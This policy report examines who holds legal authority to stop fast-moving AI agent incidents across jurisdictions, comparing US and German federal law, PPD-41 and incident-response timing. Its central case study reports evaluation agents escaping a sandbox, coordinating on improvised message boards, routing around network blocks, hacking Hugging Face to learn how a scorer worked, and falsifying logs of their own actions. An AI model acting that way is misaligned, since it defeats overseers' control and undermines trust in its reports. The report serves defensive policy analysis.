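# Who responds when AI failures move fast and cross jurisdictions

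## Response authority and how federations divide it

Response authority is the legal power to take or order action that contains an incident while it is happening. In a federation, the constitution divides power, including power over emergencies, between a national government and the governments of states, provinces or, in Germany, Länder. When a flood or an epidemic crosses internal borders, several governments may each hold part of the response authority, and private firms may own much of the important equipment. AI agents raise the same problem, but faster. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or making payments, to reach a goal. It can do damage in many places before an official in any of them has learned where it is running.

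Suppose a software firm in one state sells an agent that manages staff logins for hospitals and county offices. The agent runs in a data center in a second state. One morning it misclassifies a routine security alert and starts revoking logins, and within an hour it has disabled appointment, payroll and emergency dispatch systems in ten other states. The governors of those ten states must deal with the damage, but the firm and the data center are outside their borders. The governor of the state with the data center could send police there, but may have no victims in that state to justify it. The firm can shut the agent off if its engineers notice the problem and its managers agree. Federal officials regularly deal with interstate commerce, but they can't order the firm, the data center or a hospital to do anything unless a law gives them that power.

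Agents differ in how much they do alone. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a range from tools that propose an action and wait for human approval to systems that run continuously unless a human overrides them. The login agent is near the autonomous end. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on AI systems from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. Nobody attacked the login agent, so what happened that morning counts as a malfunction. In May 2026, NIST was still planning its recommendations for responding to incidents of this kind.

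Who can end an incident also depends on where the underlying model runs. A hosted model runs only on computers controlled by its developer or by a cloud company under contract to the developer. An open-weight model has public trained parameters (weights), so anyone with the hardware can run it. If the login agent uses a hosted model, the developer can end the incident from one place. If it uses an open-weight model, whoever runs that copy can still switch it off, but an order to the developer has no effect, and other copies keep running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centers and much harder once it has spread to machines such as personal computers. Wasil, Smith and colleagues add in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that a government has few options once weights have spread,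 because nobody can recall them.

### Five powers that do not stop an agent

Organizations other than governments can also have response authority. A hospital may disconnect its own servers without asking permission or knowing who caused the problem. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A government, however, has to know which developer is responsible before it can order that developer to act.

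Governments hold many powers over AI firms that are easily mistaken for the authority to respond to incidents, most commonly the power to require incident reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, which typically goes one way, from industry to the authority, after the event. The slides describe incident response as containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, all in real time. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, states the distinction directly, writing that "reporting is not response". The NIST slides list among common pitfalls the assumption that a reporting mandate can substitute for response capability.

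Coordination comes closer to response authority. It means arranging the actions of bodies that keep their own powers, without being able to give them orders. A federal agency might have the login firm, the owner of the data center and ten state security offices on one call by 9:30. That may be enough if everyone agrees, but if the firm's lawyers want another hour, the agency can only argue with them.

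Investigation is the power to inspect, demand records and establish what happened. American workplace safety law separates it sharply from response. Under *Section 13* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must tell the employer and employees about the danger and that he is recommending that the Secretary of Labor seek relief from a federal court. If the court issues a restraining order without notice to the employer, the order lasts at most five days. Federal mine inspectors have response authority as well, because they may order miners out of a dangerous area themselves.

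Regulation sets rules in advance, such as requirements to test a product, keep logs and publish a safety plan. A firm that breaks them may have to pay a fine. Some regulators can also suspend a license immediately, which gives them response authority, whatever their statute calls it. Liability determines who pays for the damage afterward. A judge may also order a defendant to stop, but someone first has to identify the defendant, file a case and bring evidence, which is hard to do within an hour.

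One government could therefore hold all five powers over the login firm and still have no legal power to make anyone turn the agent off while the dispatch systems failed. It could receive the firm's report, convene the call, demand the logs, fine the firm for skipping a test and help the hospitals recover their losses.

Legal authority is also no use to someone who cannot or does not use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Anyone present was entitled to press the stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine. Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible,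 the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. These shares are rough because they come from machine coding of a public database, but they are a reason to doubt that a new statute would be enough for incidents like the login case.

### Ways to allocate a power

Constitutions and statutes assign powers over emergencies in roughly five ways. German law has an example of each, most of them in the *Basic Law*, the country's constitution.

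- The national government alone holds the power. The German federation makes the law on air transport, and federal authorities administer it.
- The states alone hold it. Immediate emergency response through disaster control is a matter for the Länder, according to *Laws/ordinances*, a page on an information portal that the federal and Länder governments share.
- Both hold it, which makes it a concurrent power. The Länder may pass laws against communicable diseases as long as, and as far as, the federation has not passed its own.
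- The states hold it until a stated condition arises, and then the center may take over. If a natural disaster or accident endangers more than one Land, the federal government may instruct Land governments to lend their police to other Länder.
- A government delegates it to a private or technical body. Foreign air traffic control organizations that hold a European authorization may provide their services in Germany.

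The response to the login agent would differ under each arrangement. If states hold exclusive power, ten governors must each make a decision that applies only in their own state. They may also struggle to identify their counterparts in other states. In Germany, for example, the Länder's disaster laws differ in how they assign responsibility. Concurrent power provides a backup if one government is slow, but it also allows contradictory orders. One governor might tell the firm to shut down the agent while another wants it left running until the hospitals have their logins back.

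Conditional takeover seems to suit an incident that crosses borders, but someone has to establish that the condition is met, and much depends on how the clause is worded. The German disaster clause lets the federal government move police and soldiers but does not mention orders to a private company. The clause on international terrorism seems a more useful model. It allows the federation to pass laws letting its criminal police take on a threat when the threat crosses a Land boundary, when no particular Land's police are clearly responsible, or when a Land asks them to. The second condition would suit an AI agent that nobody has yet located.

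Delegation can be the fastest of these arrangements. An air traffic controller, for example, can divert an aircraft without first calling a ministry. This depends on pre-delegated authority, which is permission given before an incident for a named person or automatic device to act without asking again. Such permission weakens public control over whoever holds it. The *Basic Law* addresses that problem for motorways by letting the federation run them through a private-law company but forbidding it to sell any share in the company.

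### The American rules

In the United States, Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. These reserved powers include the states' police power, which is the general power to make laws for public health, safety, welfare and morals. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022) explains that the federal government has no equivalent power. An emergency does not create one. When the government cited the Great Depression to defend an economic statute in 1935, the Supreme Court replied, "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power".

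A state law that let a governor disconnect a hospital's servers would rest on the police power, while a federal law against the login agent would rest on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court reads the commerce power broadly where the activity is economic. In 2005 it let Congress prohibit even medical marijuana that people grew and used within one state, because of the combined effect on interstate commerce. It had earlier struck down a federal ban on guns near schools and a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, neither of which regulated economic activity. In 2012 it held that Congress cannot use the power to force people into commerce. A firm with paying customers in ten states is already in commerce, so a statute that let a federal official stop its agent would probably be constitutional. Congress has not passed one, and Perez finds no American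 legal instrument specific to AI that lets anyone halt a running system.

Congress could also override state authority through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a preempting provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private actors, not states. A statute could meet both conditions by giving one federal official the power to stop AI agents and freeing firms from any conflicting state order. A president generally cannot preempt state law alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that an executive order of December 2025 could not displace state AI laws without an act of Congress.

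The federal government may not, however, give orders to state officials. The Supreme Court established this anti-commandeering rule in *New York v. United States* (1992), which held that Congress may not compel states to enact or administer a federal regulatory program. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officers and struck down a requirement that local police run background checks on people buying handguns. *Murphy*, which concerned a federal law forbidding states to authorize sports betting, extended it to prohibitions. One reason the Court gave in *Murphy* was that voters should be able to tell which government to blame. In the case of the login agent, a federal official with the right statute could order the firm to shut the agent down but could not order the state police to go to the data center and do it.

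The rule has limits that matter for AI incidents. Counties and states own many of the systems that an agent might disable, and Congress may regulate them as owners. In 2000 the Court upheld a federal privacy law that bound state motor vehicle departments, because the law regulated the states as owners of databases and did not make them regulate their own citizens. Congress can also pay for cooperation, but the agreement has to be in place before the incident. A state might accept a grant on condition that it keeps a response team and follows federal instructions. The Constitution Annotated notes, however, that in 2012 the Court rejected a condition that threatened states' existing Medicaid money, because the threat left them no real choice.

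Germany does nearly the opposite. The Länder carry out most federal laws, and when they do so on federal commission, they must follow instructions from the highest federal authorities. Those instructions normally go to the top of the Land administration, but the federal government may bypass it when it considers the matter urgent. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Printz*, cited Germany, Switzerland and the European Union as systems in which the constituent states implement central law, partly in the belief that this protects local independence better than a separate central bureaucracy would. Which system responds faster may depend on the failure. A German ministry can use the officials nearest to the problem, which helps if someone has to visit twenty hospitals. If the AI agent runs on a developer's servers, an American federal official with statutory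 authority could go straight to the developer without needing local officials.

### Four questions for any arrangement

These systems can be compared on four questions: who decides, on what trigger, how fast, and who can reverse the decision. A trigger is the fact or finding that allows or obliges someone to act. Under the German disaster clause, the federal government decides, and the trigger is a natural disaster or accident that endangers more than one Land. The clause sets no deadline, and the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the Land governments sit, can demand at any time that the measures end. For the login agent, American law written for AI designates no official to decide, and the other three questions cannot be answered without one.

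Perez asks a similar set of questions about stopping machines of any kind: what it is technically possible to stop, who has the authority, what evidence suffices, and whose knowledge counts. Whose knowledge counts affects who decides, since an official who cannot read an agent's logs will in practice depend on someone who can. The same question was central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models and the company denied that the evidence justified the order. Such arguments take days, and Wasil and colleagues had recommended in 2024 that the federal government settle the triggers and each agency's responsibilities beforehand and rehearse them in drills.

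The power to reverse a shutdown deserves more attention than it gets, because a shutdown can itself cause harm. If the login agent holds the only working administrator accounts, shutting it down at 9:30 may keep the hospitals locked out for the rest of the day, and someone will need the authority to order it back on.

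## How fast AI agent incidents move and who can stop them

The login agent is hypothetical, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is documented almost to the minute. The OpenAI agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, but nobody had instructed them to attack another company. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities.

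### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the victim, published first, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, and it later published a technical report. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face also released a detailed timeline, which skybrian-links excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The following sequence combines these accounts.

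| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. On-call staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, the internal store that supplies them with software packages. OpenAI takes it offline and starts repairs. |
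| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents build a new message board and reach the public internet. |
| July 9, 02:28 UTC | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins. |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them for the others. |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds join in. |
| July 13, 14:14 UTC | The last recorded action. Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access that day. |
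| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, and says that it has reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It does not know which model was involved. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | An alert shows unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
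| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 25 | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage. |

According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI first described the attack as a search for the test's answers. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. A responder relying on OpenAI's first description might expect the attack to end once the agents had the answers. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack, even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

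METR has strong evidence of what the agents did, although its staff relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. METR's remit did not include how well OpenAI responded, so the main source on that is OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI is fairly candid in it, conceding that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and that in early July the leaders in charge of detection did not grasp the message board's significance.

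On July 5 and 6, OpenAI engineers removed the agents' shared password from new research jobs and blocked the vulnerable routes, but a day after the restart other agents were leaving messages by a different method. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), by a Microsoft security researcher who used to study disasters, compares this with people who lose their phone network and turn to whatever channel still works. It also describes an earlier case, beginning in May, in which OpenAI agents left around 17,000 edits on a dormant German programming wiki. Simon worked from published accounts, not the transcripts, and he accepts that shared training or similar instructions could explain why agents hit on the same method independently. Whether or not they did, closing one channel may not be enough to stop agents from leaving messages.

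Removing the leading coordinator may not be enough either. On July 9, one agent was sending about a fifth of the work assignments on the board. By July 11, its share had dropped to around 5 percent because it had become less active and other coordinators had become more active.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company dates the detection to the week of July 13, so it probably cut off access within a day or two of noticing. Commercial AI models then refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually take days. The worst of the attack had come on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within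 minutes on any day. It was also lucky that, early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not establish.

Law enforcement therefore knew of the intrusion by July 16 at the latest, but Hugging Face could not tell it whose agents were responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the attack themselves. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, ten days after the attack ended. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill names the incident as an example.

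### What counts as a control incident

Anthropic, Google and Meta were also among the companies whose models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations or websites that summer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the federal government's preferred term.

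An SI control incident occurs when at least one agent "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that its operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An SI control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

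An event can be a control incident even if nobody outside the company is harmed. On May 8 an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, which was probably a near-miss. Agents succeeded on May 26, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that was a control incident by any reading. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), sets a much higher threshold for "loss of control", reserving the term for failures of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

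A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident in that it is defined by its source, an AI system, rather than by its target. In a cybersecurity incident, someone threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data without lawful authority, or breaks the rules that protect them. In July, a control incident at OpenAI caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. But an agent can cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving a machine it was supposed to leave alone. When an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijacking is an ordinary cybersecurity matter.

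The login agent's malfunction is harder to classify because revoking logins was its job. Whether it caused a control incident depends on whether its permissions carried an implicit limit, such as never locking out emergency dispatchers. If a law used the agencies' definition as its trigger, officials might be left arguing over whether such a limit existed while the dispatch systems were down.

Several of the agencies' ten practices concern shutdown. Before an incident, an operator should write a policy that sets its response to defined scenarios, prepare to enforce the policy automatically, and build ways to block or terminate agents quickly. During an incident, it should preserve evidence and shut down the unwanted activity, then verify that containment works before letting the agents resume. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart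 a project, once they know the risks.

These practices address weaknesses in OpenAI's response. A written policy might have stopped the run on June 27, when the decision fell to on-call staff, and a stricter check might have delayed the restart on July 7.

The agencies ask operators to open a channel for affected third parties to report problems, coordinate with those parties, notify government and share information publicly. Such a channel could have helped in July, when Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but didn't know whom to contact. The agencies still list a common scale for scoring incident severity as future work, so two companies could reasonably disagree about which events are serious.

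All ten practices are voluntary. The guidance sets no penalty for companies that ignore them and gives no official the power to step in. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and say only that they may apply to businesses that deploy such agents, such as the firm behind the login agent.

### Response time

Response time is the interval between the start of harm and its containment. It has four parts:

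T = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Detection ends when somebody notices the harm. Attribution means finding out which agent is causing it and who runs that agent. The decision is made when someone with the authority to act chooses to do so, and execution means carrying out that choice. The sum is exact only if each step starts after the previous one ends. A good team will prepare a shutdown while still investigating, which shortens T.

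OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on July 8. The company detected the incident eleven days later and attributed it a day after that. Attribution might have taken much longer without help from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI made the link partly by finding that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials the agents had collected, and that an OpenAI server name appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. The first containment measures followed within hours, but OpenAI did not completely halt the research model until July 25.

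Hugging Face finished much sooner, two days after the agents first ran commands on its servers. It could skip most of the attribution because it needed to know which connections to cut, but not who was at the other end.

A government order to stop OpenAI would not have shortened the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody knew until July 20 that the order should go to OpenAI. Such an order might have brought forward the full halt of the research model by up to five days. Intervening in the earlier decisions looks more promising. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had detected the problem, knew which evaluation was causing it and could have ended the run. A rule requiring them to stop, or to get someone else's approval before restarting, might have prevented the July attack. An official could have enforced that rule only if OpenAI had told the government about the June alert.

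How much a delay costs depends on how the harm grows. Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has compromised N₀ systems and the number doubles every 10 minutes. After t minutes it is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/10)

If officials have detected the agent and identified its operator but need 90 minutes to decide, the number of compromised systems doubles nine times, from ten to 5,120. If someone with pre-delegated authority decides within 10 minutes, the number doubles once, to twenty, and the final damage is 256 times smaller.

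Saving 80 minutes on detection would help just as much. However, government authority can most directly shorten the decision, by settling in advance who may act and under what conditions. A binding order can also speed up execution when a company is reluctant, but it doesn't help anyone notice the agent or find out who runs it. Governments may be able to improve detection and attribution by requiring firms to keep logs and report incidents, but firms have to comply before the emergency.

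Hasty decisions carry their own risks. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that ordinary incident response methods are inadequate for AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Responders may then misjudge how far the problem extends and suspend far more than they need to. In at least 96 of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had also falsified part of the log of their own actions, though as far as METR could tell, this happened only in small tests. An official who orders a shutdown based on such a log may be relying on a record that the agent has edited.

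The case for speed weakens when the harm does not grow exponentially. If the same agent started with ten systems and added one every 10 minutes, a 90-minute wait would leave 19 compromised systems instead of 5,120. Exponential growth also eventually stops. Doubling every 10 minutes for five hours would turn one compromised system into more than a billion, which no real incident is likely to reach. If the agent starts with one system and only 200 share the weakness it exploits, it will have compromised all of them after about 76 minutes. The last 14 minutes of the wait would add no compromised systems, but they would keep the existing ones down for longer. Most of the harm in the login case would build up this way. That agent can lock out only its vendor's customers, but every extra hour without emergency dispatch is dangerous.

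Activity in the July attack did not double steadily either. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that most of them occurred on one day. Participation jumped on July 11, after one agent posted a technique that worked and another reproduced it. More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11, and activity fell when their runs ended. The factor of 512 would greatly overstate the effect of a 90-minute delay in an incident like this one.

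The delay would still have mattered on July 11. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters, and 90 minutes is about a ninth of that. But OpenAI lost eleven days to slow detection, and better decisions during the attack could not have recovered that time.

### Control points

A control point is a place where someone can stop an agent. A government rarely holds one unless it runs the agent or owns the system under attack, so it usually has to send its orders to someone who does. The speeds below are rough estimates for a well-prepared organization that has already decided to act.

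| Control point | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Minutes for a hosted model with a tested shutdown procedure | Copies of open-weight models that other people run; files and programs the agent has left elsewhere |
| Cloud host | The company that rents out the computers | Minutes, once it knows which customer or machine to cut off | Copies on other clouds or on private hardware |
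| Deployer | The business or person running the agent | Seconds to minutes, if someone is watching | Other deployers' agents; accounts the agent has taken over elsewhere |
| Account or credential issuer | The service that issued the password, access token or payment account | Seconds to minutes for each credential | Access through other services' credentials or through software flaws |
| Network | Whoever runs the firewall or the internet connection | Seconds to minutes for a known address | Activity inside the network; traffic hidden among ordinary web use |
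| Victim | The owner of the system under attack | Minutes after detection, without knowing who runs the agent | The agent itself, which may move on to another target |

In July OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so the two most powerful control points depended on the same monitoring and failed together. A separate deployer might have noticed what the developer missed. The evaluation ran without the automatic guardrails OpenAI already had on its public products. OpenAI later concluded that those guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The shutdown was also hard to complete. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but six days later it found and stopped another version still in use.

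The attack also passed through Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. The agents broke into an application that a customer was running there and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal says that nobody compromised its own platform. It could have shut down the customer's application if it had noticed the break-in. That would have removed one relay, but the models would have kept running in OpenAI's research environment.

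Services that issue credentials could have acted earlier. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where any scanning tool might have found them first. If Hugging Face had revoked them that day, the agents would have had to find another way in. Once inside, they collected more credentials from Hugging Face's servers and also used accounts on four other services. Each service could revoke only its own credentials, and none could see the whole attack.

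On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through Artifactory. OpenAI did not deny all outgoing traffic from the research environment until July 20. An internet provider would have had more trouble stopping the agents, because they passed data through ordinary public services such as text-sharing and screenshot sites. Blocking those sites would have inconvenienced many people uninvolved in the attack.

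Hugging Face, the victim, held the weakest of these control points in one respect, because it could protect its own servers but could not switch off any of the agents. It was still the first to end the attack, but it could not prevent further attacks elsewhere. On July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents inside OpenAI running on another unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory and then take over part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

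In the login case, each hospital could likewise protect itself by disabling the agent's administrator account, unless the agent had already locked out everyone with permission to do so.

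## Cyber incidents: coordination without command

If one of the hospitals in the login case had asked the federal government for help, officials would probably have treated the failure as a cyber incident. *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41, has set out the federal response to such incidents since President Barack Obama signed it in July 2016. It names a lead agency in advance to direct or coordinate each part of the response, but gives these agencies no additional power over the companies involved or over each other.

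### How PPD-41 divides the work

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardizes the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers or of the infrastructure they control. The definition does not require an attacker, so the login agent's malfunction would fit. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The loss of emergency dispatch in ten states would almost certainly qualify.

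Federal agencies then work along three lines at once. The FBI leads threat response. It investigates at the victim's site, collects evidence, identifies who is responsible, finds other victims and looks for ways to disrupt the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads asset response through what is now CISA. CISA helps victims protect their systems, looks for others with the same weakness and works out what else might fail. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

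The affected owner handles the rest of the response. A hospital, for example, decides what to disconnect, what to tell patients and when to bring a system back online, and the federal government typically stays out of those decisions. An affected federal agency has primary responsibility for keeping its own operations going.

The White House wanted the directive to end confusion about whom to contact. When Obama's homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, announced it, she said companies and citizens too often asked, "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk, *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*). The hospitals in the login case could call either CISA or the FBI, and the agency they called would alert the other. But the FBI would find no intruder to pursue, and CISA could only help restore the logins. Both agencies would soon ask the login firm to turn off its agent.

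For a significant incident, the agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior White House committees can convene one, as can any two agencies that regularly take part in federal cyber planning. The government must form one when the incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. States, companies and foreign governments may join. The group is meant to coordinate the agencies without changing their legal powers or chains of command. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless its head agrees otherwise. The government formed such groups after the SolarWinds espionage campaign in December 2020 and the attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in March 2021, and it invited private companies to join the second.

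Federal agencies also share a severity scale, which AI incidents still lack.

| Level | Name | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public safety, security, the economy or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect |
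| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, government stability or lives |

Level 3 is the threshold for a significant incident. The scale helps agencies agree on how many people to call in. A higher level brings no additional legal power, so an official who could not order the login firm to act at level 2 still could not at level 5.

### What has changed since 2016

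Nothing seems to have replaced PPD-41, and the national plan that puts it into practice also dates from 2016. CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* describes an update, on which the agency took public comments until February 14, 2025, but no final version appears to have followed. The draft, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), still bases the whole response on PPD-41. According to SecurityWeek, it has a detection phase, in which officials determine whether an incident is significant, and a response phase for containment and recovery. The draft also acknowledges that the country needs further planning documents for more specific problems. One of these could reasonably cover AI agents.

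President Trump's June 2026 policy makes the director of the NSA the national manager for national security systems, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. These are mainly military and intelligence systems, so the policy would not help a hospital. In *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the White House announced an effort that may yet change the arrangement for other systems.

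The people and offices behind the directive have changed much more than its text. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chair of the group that sets policy during an incident. The White House abolished that post in 2018, and Congress later created a national cyber director. The current director, Sean Cairncross, is leaving after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to scale back the center that the directive relies on for intelligence support.

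CISA has lost around 1,000 workers, as Starks (2026) notes in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, and it has no seat on the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that the nominee avoided questions about staffing and budget at his confirmation hearing. These losses matter more to a coordinator, which needs staff to help people, than they would to a regulator, which can still issue orders with few staff.

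### Where command does exist

When CISA faces a serious threat, it can issue an emergency directive that requires federal civilian agencies to act by a deadline. On the night of December 13, 2020, hours after news of the SolarWinds campaign broke, it told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected software immediately and to confirm by noon the next day. In early 2024 it gave them about 48 hours to disconnect an Ivanti remote-access product. The directives do not bind the military, the intelligence agencies, the states or private companies, although many companies follow them voluntarily.

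CISA also issues standing directives. *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one from 2026 on which security updates agencies should install first. Federal agencies are still breached even though CISA can give them orders. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture all disclosed breaches within a few weeks that autumn. An order to disconnect a product works only after someone has recognized that the product is dangerous.

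The FBI can access private machines if a judge approves. In early 2021, hackers exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange left web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder send commands to a server remotely. Microsoft published fixes on March 2, but they did not remove web shells already installed, and hundreds of American owners had not removed theirs by April. A federal court in Houston then gave the FBI permission to remove them. Agents sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. They did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for other malware, and most owners learned of the operation afterward.

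The FBI used the same method in December 2023 against the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon used to hide attacks on American infrastructure. With warrants, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in homes and small offices and blocked the routers' contact with the machines controlling them. Restarting a router undid the block, and a router too old for security updates could then be infected again.

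Both operations depended on a rule of criminal procedure that is unusually well suited to harm that spans many jurisdictions. A warrant normally covers property in one judicial district, but since December 2016 a single magistrate judge has been able to authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts if the investigation concerns criminal damage to those computers. The FBI therefore did not need a separate judge for every district with an infected router, or any governor's agreement.

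The rule would help less with AI agents. It requires that someone has committed the relevant crime, which is doubtful in the login case because the firm had permission to manage the accounts. It is also unclear whose crime it is when an agent breaks into a company without instructions. Speed is also a problem. The Exchange operation began more than five weeks after Microsoft's announcement. A court can act faster in an emergency, but investigators first have to show the judge which machines they mean to enter and how. The FBI also has to know that its command will work safely on computers it has never seen, which required extensive testing in the router case. Warrants look more useful for removing programs an agent has left behind than for stopping the agent.

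### What the states can do

A state's chief information security officer usually has authority over the computers of state executive agencies. Counties, cities, school districts and public hospitals often run their systems separately. A governor can declare an emergency and send the National Guard, whose cyber units remain under the governor's command while on state duty.

Texas faced a situation similar to the login case in August 2019, when ransomware hit more than 20 local governments on the same morning through a company that managed their computers. The state activated its emergency operations center, sent in teams from state agencies, a university and the National Guard, and within a week had moved every affected government from response to recovery. All the victims were in one state, so one governor could coordinate the help. If the company's customers had been in ten states, each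 state would have needed its own effort or an agreement to borrow another state's teams.

St. Paul, Minnesota, shows how long outside help can take to arrive. The city noticed an attack on July 25, 2025, and shut down much of its own network to contain it. Governor Tim Walz called up the National Guard's cyber specialists on July 29, after the city concluded that the attack exceeded what its own staff and contractors could handle. A four-day wait is reasonable for help rebuilding a city's systems, but it would be no use against an agent that spreads in an hour. The city had already taken the step that mattered most for containment, shutting down its own network, before the Guard was called up.

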